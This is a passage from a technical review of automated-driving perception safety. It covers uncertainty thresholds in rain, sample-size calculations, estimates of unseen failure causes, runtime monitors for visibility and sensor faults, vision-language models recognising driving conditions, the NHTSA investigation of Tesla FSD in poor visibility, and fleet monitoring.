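The simulated result has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 6.7 injuries per 100,000 encounters, but that interval reflects only the randomness of the simulation. More runs would narrow it but would not correct a wrong assumption or add a missing factor.

### When a performance target fails in rain

A developer can try to keep a detector's error rate below a performance target by discarding its uncertain detections. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a discard threshold chosen under one condition still meets the target under another. The target limited the share of wrong detections among those the system accepted, averaged over frames. They trained four copies of PointPillars, a LiDAR detector, and combined their outputs. One measure of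 uncertainty was how low the copies' average confidence was that a car was present, and a second was how much the copies disagreed about the position and size of the box.

The usual way to judge such a measure is a separation score called AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Patel and Jung selected a threshold in clear weather for a limit of 10% and used it unchanged in rain. With the confidence-based measure, the results in one random division of the data were:

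| | Clear weather | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Separation score | 0.844 | 0.856 |
| Wrong detections before discarding (all data) | 33% | 42% |
| Wrong detections among those accepted, average over frames | 9% | 17% |

The share of wrong detections that got through almost doubled and exceeded the limit. The separation score did not fall, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the problem.

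This is because AUROC depends only on how well the measure ranks correct detections against wrong ones, not on how many of each there are. As an invented example, suppose a threshold always accepts 90% of correct detections and 10% of wrong ones. If the share of wrong detections rises from 33% to 42%, the share of accepted detections that are wrong rises from 5.2% to 7.4%, although the ranking has not changed. In the real data, the wrong detections were also distributed differently over the frames, which raised the average further.

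Distance had a more visible effect. On KITTI, the box-disagreement measure's score fell from 0.915 for near cars to 0.845 for far ones, while the share of wrong detections rose from 34% to 76%.

Rain may not have caused the change in the first comparison, because the rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic. But the problem for a safety decision is the same whatever the cause, because a threshold that met the target in one set of conditions did not meet it in another.

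A stricter threshold also rejects more correct detections. At a limit of 1%, the transferred thresholds that met the target accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, so the planner would receive few false detections but miss most of the real cars. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target that limits missed objects.

### How many recordings a target requires

Showing that a target holds in rain takes a minimum number of independent recordings. Suppose the true share of wrong detections is just above the limit α, and each recording is either entirely free of wrong accepted detections or contains nothing else. The chance that all n recordings are free of them is then about (1 − α)ⁿ. If a system this bad may pass with a probability of at most δ′, the number of recordings must satisfy:

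n ≥ ln(δ′) / ln(1 − α)

Patel and Jung use δ′ = 0.025 for the test. For a limit of 1%, ln(0.025) / ln(0.99) = 367.04, so the test requires at least 368 independent recordings.

| Limit | Minimum number of independent recordings without a wrong accepted detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36 |
| 1% | 368 |
| 0.1% | 3,688 |

If even one accepted detection is wrong, these numbers rise. Selecting the threshold requires separate data. For the 1% limit, with the 5% error probability that Patel and Jung allow, this means at least another 299 recordings.

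The rain data are far too limited to show that wrong detections are rare. The data used to select thresholds and the data used to test them each contained only 9 to 12 rainy scenes. Even if detection had been correct in all 12, that could have shown only that the share of wrong detections was below about 27%.

In one random division, the test part contained 414 rainy frames, which would meet the requirement of 368 if each frame counted as a separate recording. But the labelled frames of a nuScenes scene are only half a second apart, so consecutive frames show the same cars on the same wet road from nearly the same position. A reflection that looks like a car may cause false detections in 20 of a scene's 40 or so frames, while a scene without such a reflection may have none. Dividing frames at random also means that one frame may help to select the threshold and its near-duplicate may then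 test it.

Patel and Jung ran 240 tests in which they transferred a threshold between conditions. 168 tests gave a clear answer when they counted frames, but only five did when they counted whole recorded sequences, and none of those five showed that a target had been exceeded. The rain result therefore remains a warning that developers should follow up with more data. Even whole sequences may not be fully independent, since several can come from the same drive.

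Before recording any data, a team can use the formula to calculate how many separate rainy drives to plan. The team may deliberately drive in rain more often than customers do. This does not distort the error rate measured in rain, but the team must then weight that rate by how much customers actually drive in rain when it calculates the overall risk.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

All these calculations cover only factors that developers know about. Statistics cannot identify an unknown factor, but the number of factors seen only once gives a clue to how much is still missing. The Good-Turing estimate, which *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) describes for words in documents, is:

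chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all observations

Suppose engineers examine 1,000 detector failures from separate drives and assign each a main cause. If 30 causes appear only once, about 3% of future failures will have a cause not yet on the list.

If the engineers remove one of the 1,000 failures at random, there is a 30 in 1,000 chance that it is the only one with its cause, so that its cause would have been new to somebody who had seen only the other 999. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, states that, on average, this ratio exactly equals the share of failures whose causes would still be unseen after one fewer observation.

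The estimate is also correct for the invented fleet that might meet 11,000 types of rare situation. After 100 million kilometres, the fleet would have had about 20,000 encounters with such situations, and 3,679 types would have appeared exactly once. The estimate is therefore 3,679 / 20,000, or 18%, which matches the true share of encounters that would involve a new type. The engineers can calculate it without knowing how many types exist.

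The method has four main limitations:

- The observations must be independent. If a sofa on the motorway appears in 40 consecutive frames, it counts as seen 40 times instead of once. The number of types seen once falls, and the estimate becomes too optimistic.
- The future must resemble the past. Failures collected before electric scooters became common contain no information about how often scooters will cause them.
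- The result depends on the categories. "Glare" may have appeared 50 times, but "glare from a wet road with a pedestrian in dark clothing" only once.
- The estimate concerns frequency and ignores severity. The 3% of future failures with an unlisted cause could account for most of the deaths.

A low count of causes seen only once can also make unseen causes seem rarer than they are. If no cause appears exactly once among 1,000 failures, the estimated share of failures from unseen causes is zero, but a cause behind one failure in 1,000 would still have a 37% chance of being absent from the sample.

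*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea from unseen conditions to those with fewer than a chosen number of examples, and estimates the share of operation that falls into them. It also proposes a version that weights each condition by its consequences. Its tests used hospital records and movement data from wearable sensors, not vehicle data. When conditions were finely divided, about 95% of operation fell into those with fewer than five examples.

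That figure depends heavily on the categories. In one of the wearable datasets, adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement increased the number of observed conditions from 14 to 78 and raised the estimated blind spot. The published figures also use each condition's share of the sample as its true probability. This gives unseen conditions a probability of zero, which is the error the Good-Turing estimate is meant to avoid. A car developer could adopt the method but would have to justify the categories and calculate the unseen part separately.

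In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, some of them at Audi, used a neural network to sort recorded motorway traffic into categories. They then assumed that one more category existed with a chosen frequency, and calculated how many scenarios they would need to observe every category at least once with a given confidence. For the extra category alone, if it makes up 0.1% of scenarios, a team needs ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or 2,995, independent scenarios to see it at least once with 95% confidence.

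This gives a team a clear point to stop collecting data, but only for categories at least as common as the one it assumed. Finer categories describe traffic better but require more data. The network also received only vehicle positions and speeds, so the method can reveal an unfamiliar manoeuvre but not an unfamiliar kind of glare.

### Bounding the remaining risk

No current proposal provides a reliable upper bound on the risk from unknown factors. Putze and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability of harm, but they assume that developers know all the triggering conditions. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the amount of road testing and found that each had substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace long test drives in real traffic.

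One proposal is to choose test routes with many difficult situations. If a route has 20 times as much rain as normal driving, each failure in rain would count one twentieth as much in the final estimate. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had applied this correction to real test drives, and a route differs from normal driving in many ways besides rain. Another proposal is to start from the results of earlier vehicles, so that the new vehicle needs less testing. But even a small software change can alter a system's behaviour, and there is no standard way to decide how much the old results should count.

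Developers could try to bound the unknown part by assuming that every new type of situation causes a severe injury. In the invented fleet, a car meets a new type every 27,200 kilometres, or every 544 hours at 50 km/h, so the bound would be about 1,800 severe injuries per million hours. That is roughly 12,000 times the limit of 0.15 from BMW's example, which is too high to be useful. To meet the limit, at most one in 12,000 new situations could cause a severe injury, and even that would leave no allowance for injuries from other causes. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 37,000 independent new situations without a severe injury, ten times as many as the 3,679 types that this fleet has yet to meet.

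Developers could withhold some known situations from training and use them in tests as if they were new. The result would apply to unknown situations only if these were no harder than the withheld ones, which nobody can check in advance. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) argues that developers can never completely disregard uncertainty about factors missing from their model when a system operates in an open environment.

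Some of the risk therefore remains when a vehicle goes on sale. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to track safety indicators and feed experience from the road back into development. Werling and colleagues give the example of a team that works around the clock to analyse every emergency stopping manoeuvre in the customer fleet. If such manoeuvres cluster on one stretch of road, the team can switch the system off there before anyone has identified the cause.

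## Detecting risk factors while vehicles are in service

A team can analyse an emergency stop only after it has happened. While driving, the car itself has to notice that conditions have become too difficult, and early enough to slow down or alert the driver. It can monitor three things:

- An ODD monitor checks whether the current conditions, such as rain, light and road type, are within the ODD.
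- A sensor-health monitor checks whether each sensor still delivers data of the expected quality.
- An uncertainty monitor checks whether the trained model is unsure of its output or is receiving input unlike its training data.

All three help the car decide whether it can still rely on its detector, but each can mislead it. In these hypothetical cases, one monitor gives the wrong answer and another the right one:

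| Situation | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A sofa lies on a dry motorway in daylight | ODD monitor: no alarm, because road, weather and light are within the ODD | Uncertainty monitor: the object is unlike the training data |
| Dense fog shortens the range of an intact LiDAR | Sensor-health monitor: the LiDAR is failing | ODD monitor: visibility is below the limit |
| A camera freezes on a clear day | Uncertainty monitor: no alarm, because the last good frame looks familiar | Sensor-health monitor: the image has stopped changing |

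A car that reacts to an alarm from any of the three will miss fewer problems, but it will also react to the false alarms of all three.

### Readable rules for unreliable conditions

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor that predicts from the conditions whether a detector is likely to miss an object, and shows which conditions are to blame. It describes each camera image by eight properties: weather, type of scene, time of day, brightness, contrast, clearness, and whether the image is blurry or low in contrast. An algorithm groups similar images into clusters and learns how reliable the detector is in each. Every cluster has a typical example, the prototype, and an image belongs to the cluster to a degree:

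membership = 1 / (1 + distance² / spread²)

An image has a membership of 0.5 when its distance from the prototype equals the cluster's spread. The resulting fuzzy rules have the form "if conditions resemble this prototype, expect a missed object".

The algorithm formed ten clusters from 6,127 images in the BDD100k dataset. The detector, YOLOv5, was unreliable in two of them: dark city streets on clear nights, and certain city streets under an overcast daytime sky. Salvi and colleagues turned the clusters into a written ODD that follows ISO 34503. The ODD allows clear, partly cloudy, overcast and snowy weather on city streets and highways at any time of day, except in conditions like those in the two clusters where the detector was unreliable.

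An engineer can read and challenge such a description. For example, the permitted weather omits rain and fog, although no rule marks them as unreliable. Each exception also lists the brightness, contrast and clearness of only one prototype, so it does not define how different a dark street must be before the car may drive there. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that a single prototype may not represent its cluster well.

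They then tested the monitor on new images from within this ODD and compared it with other methods, including random alarms. The figures are shares of all images:

| Monitor | Detector errors caught | Detector errors not caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

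The fuzzy monitor raised few false alarms mainly because it raised few alarms at all. It caught about 4% of the detector's errors, while random alarms caught half. Its alarms were right about 55% of the time, compared with 46% for random alarms. Caught and missed errors should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 40% to 47%, so small differences between monitors mean little.

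Salvi and colleagues also counted hazardous errors, in which the detector missed a stopped car ahead. The fuzzy monitor caught none of them. The neural network caught about 85%, but raised false alarms in 77% of the images. There were only about a dozen hazardous errors, so this comparison is very uncertain.

According to the paper's abstract, the fuzzy monitor increases safety more than other monitors do, but its increase was the smallest in both tests. Salvi and colleagues explain that the ODD already excludes the worst conditions, which leaves little to gain. That may be true of the hazardous errors, but the detector still missed an object in roughly 40% of the images within the ODD. The readable description of weak conditions is therefore more useful than the alarms.

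The researchers also used the clusters to estimate risk. They estimated that, in the eight reliable clusters, the system missed objects in 23% of frames. They assumed a stopped car every 500 metres. At 40 km/h and ten frames a second, the car advances 1.1 metres per frame, so the chance of encountering a stopped car in any frame is 0.22%. If every miss caused a crash, the rate would be 0.23 × 0.0022 = 0.0005 crashes per frame, or one every 2.2 kilometres. This is far too pessimistic, because a crash in their scenario requires 14 consecutive misses. A useful estimate would need data on how long misses last.

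### Linking uncertainty to the causes of a hazard

An uncertainty monitor usually considers only the model and its input. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, add what engineers know about the conditions. They demonstrate the method on a system that parks a car without a driver:

1. Engineers list the system's abilities, such as detecting an obstacle, and the conditions each one depends on, such as rain, lighting and the sun's angle.
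2. They take a hazard, such as a collision with a hidden pedestrian, and draw a fault tree of its causes.
3. They divide each condition into measurable classes. Visibility between 60 and 244 metres, for example, is the second most severe class of fog, and rain is heavy from 7.7 mm an hour.
4. They convert the fault tree into a Bayesian network. Experts supply the first probabilities, and simulations can refine them.
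5. During driving, the car enters the current conditions, and the network calculates how much confidence the detector deserves.

The network also includes the model's uncertainty, which the software estimates by Monte Carlo dropout. It runs the detector several times on the same image, each time with a different random part of the neural network switched off. If the results vary widely, the uncertainty is high.

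In an invented example, when the results agree closely, the detector is correct in 99% of cases in clear air but only 85% in fog, where it can be consistently wrong. If the car estimates an 80% chance of fog, its confidence should be 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 99% = 87.8%. A monitor that used only the agreement between the results would not distinguish fog from clear air.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance show the method working in the CARLA simulator with changing weather, but they do not report how often its confidence values were right. A program also refined the ODD limits from simulated drives, but an expert reading its rules would probably reject one of them. For a certain combination of high speed and heavy rain, that rule permits driving when visibility is 2,615 metres or less and forbids it when visibility is better.

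### Recognising ODD conditions with language models

Both methods require information about the current conditions. Salvi and colleagues took the weather from the dataset's labels, and Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance took it from the simulator. A car on the road has to recognise conditions itself, and training a separate detector for each condition would take a lot of work.

Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether general vision-language models can recognise ODD conditions without special training. They collected ten photographs for each of 232 concepts, including road markings, signs, damaged surfaces and types of weather. A model was correct if it named the main concept in the photograph. For GPT-4o, the result depended heavily on the prompt:

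| Prompt | Recall | Text tokens per image |
|---|---|---|
| One list of all concepts | 40% | 1,371 |
| The model then rechecks its answer | 36% | 2,793 |
| The model first identifies the type of road | 22% | 372 |
| Five specialist roles, such as weather expert | 59% | 2,117 |
| Five specialist roles with step-by-step reasoning | 73% | 24,460 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and the images add more tokens. Identifying the type of road first made the results worse because a mistake at that stage could rule out the correct answer.

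With the best prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 73%, GPT-4o 72%, Llama 4 Maverick 67% and the smaller Molmo 45%. Llama 4 Maverick was best at weather, with 77%. Performance on the road could be lower, because the photographs were mostly taken in daylight and people chose each one to show its concept clearly. The test also did not measure false positives, since each photograph had only one label.

The researchers were able to count false positives on a second dataset, which had fewer and more familiar concepts. GPT-4o found 92% of the objects with a precision of 82%, and Gemini found 98% with a precision of 71%. False positives matter because a car that wrongly detects that it has left its ODD may stop in dense traffic.

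Ünal and colleagues conclude that a car could not depend on a model with a recall of 73%, but that such a model could be useful for checking routes in advance under human supervision. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. A car would also need the answer quickly, which is difficult with five separate queries and more than 24,000 tokens per image.

### Telling fog from a damaged sensor

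If a camera detects pedestrians only at short range, its lens may be scratched or the car may be in fog. Borth, Tiemann and Barbini, in *Meets Expectations*, therefore compare a system's performance with what they would expect from a healthy system in the same circumstances. In this invented example, 2% of cars have a badly scratched lens:

| | Clear air | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of short range with a clean lens | 1% | 90% |
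| Chance of short range with a scratched lens | 60% | 95% |
| Chance that the lens is scratched if the range is short | 55% | 2.1% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. For clear air, it is 0.02 × 0.60 / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 55%. In fog, the short range hardly changes the initial 2%, so the monitor should neither send the car for repair nor classify the lens as healthy. It has to wait for measurements in clearer weather.

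Borth and colleagues, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, use a larger Bayesian network that models each stage from the weather, through the lens and electronics, to the trained detector. In the first of two diagnoses they describe, the detection rate was too low although the rain was within the ODD and the lens had no severe scratches. The network inferred that more than 53% of the input was too noisy, which pointed to a problem in the lens or signal processing. In the second, it estimated about a 60% chance that the detector failed even at a contrast of 25 out of 100, which should always have been enough. This pointed to a problem in the trained model, whose training data might, for example, have lacked images of children.

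The weather can also hide a fault. If a lens becomes scratched as the weather improves in spring, the detection rate may stay the same and the damage may go unnoticed until autumn.

The method was calibrated with simulated and artificial images, and the paper reports no results from cars in service. The method also needs information about fog from a source other than the camera being checked. Scratches and fog both reduce contrast, so a system that estimated fog from that camera's images could misclassify scratches as fog.

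A vehicle on the road has no record of how many pedestrians it should have detected, so Borth and colleagues check earlier images against later detections. Something is wrong if the camera detects a pedestrian at 10 metres but did not detect them consistently at 20 metres, when it should have in those conditions.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

An NHTSA investigation concerns Tesla's software for detecting when poor visibility degrades its cameras' performance. Tesla introduced this software, which is already in millions of cars, when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021. Its driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies only on cameras and requires driver supervision.

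NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD software in October 2024 after reports of four crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. The conditions of concern include glare and airborne dust. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

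An alert is of little use unless it leaves the driver time to stop. At 72 km/h, a driver who takes two seconds to react travels 40 metres before braking and another 25 metres before stopping. If fog limits visibility to 50 metres, an alert triggered when an obstacle appears will come too late, so the monitor has to respond to the fog itself.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later and began developing an update to the monitor the day after the report. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla said that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced it or in which cars.

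NHTSA has since upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can seek a recall. The agency is examining whether FSD can detect degraded visibility and alert drivers early enough for them to respond (NHTSA, 2026). The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, notes that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene. It asks Tesla for:

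- the number of correct alarms, false alarms and missed conditions in tests of the visibility monitor
- the time from when a condition comes into view to its detection, and from detection to the alert
- the conditions that the system cannot recognise
- the reasons for a 2024 update that changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime
- any side effects of changes that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility

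The nine crashes show that the monitor can fail, but they cannot show how often it warns drivers in time. The question about unnecessary braking concerns the trade-off between false alarms and misses.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for some of them. By early December, no recall or end to the investigation had become public.

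### Learning from the fleet

ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to keep looking for hazards after a vehicle goes on sale. Fleet monitoring can feed new risk factors back into the analysis in four steps:

1. Cars record events such as hard braking, a driver taking over or two sensors disagreeing, and send the data to the manufacturer.
2. Engineers look for the cause and check whether it is on their list of risk factors.
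3. If it is new, they add it, search older recordings for similar cases and measure its effect.
4. They revise the risk estimate, change the software or the ODD if necessary, and repeat the tests.

The 2026 robotaxi recalls show that a single event can start this process. Comparing cars in a fleet also helps engineers distinguish a faulty car from a changed environment. If one car begins to detect fewer pedestrians than others on the same roads, the car is probably at fault. If detections fall in every car, the cause may be a change in the environment or a software update.

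Fleet monitoring misses errors that go unnoticed, because nobody reports them. A driver will notice if the car brakes for no reason, but probably not if it fails to detect a pedestrian who stays on the pavement. Suppose that in a hypothetical fleet, glare and darkness each cause 1,000 missed detections a year, and drivers notice and report 50% of those in glare but only 1% of those in the dark. The manufacturer would receive 500 reports about glare and ten about darkness, although both factors cause the same number of errors.

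Even crashes can be missing from the data. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes involving FSD, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA also began an audit of Tesla because numerous crash reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

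Manufacturers can search for unnoticed errors with the hindsight check, which finds pedestrians whom the car detected late but not those it never detected. Comparing the camera's detections with a LiDAR's reveals some of those missed pedestrians, but not the ones whom both sensors missed because of a shared factor such as spray.

People can also review randomly chosen recordings, including those in which nothing seemed to go wrong. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one of every 10,000 encounters, a team has to review about 30,000 independent encounters for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. Reviewers may still overlook a pedestrian hidden by glare in the recording.
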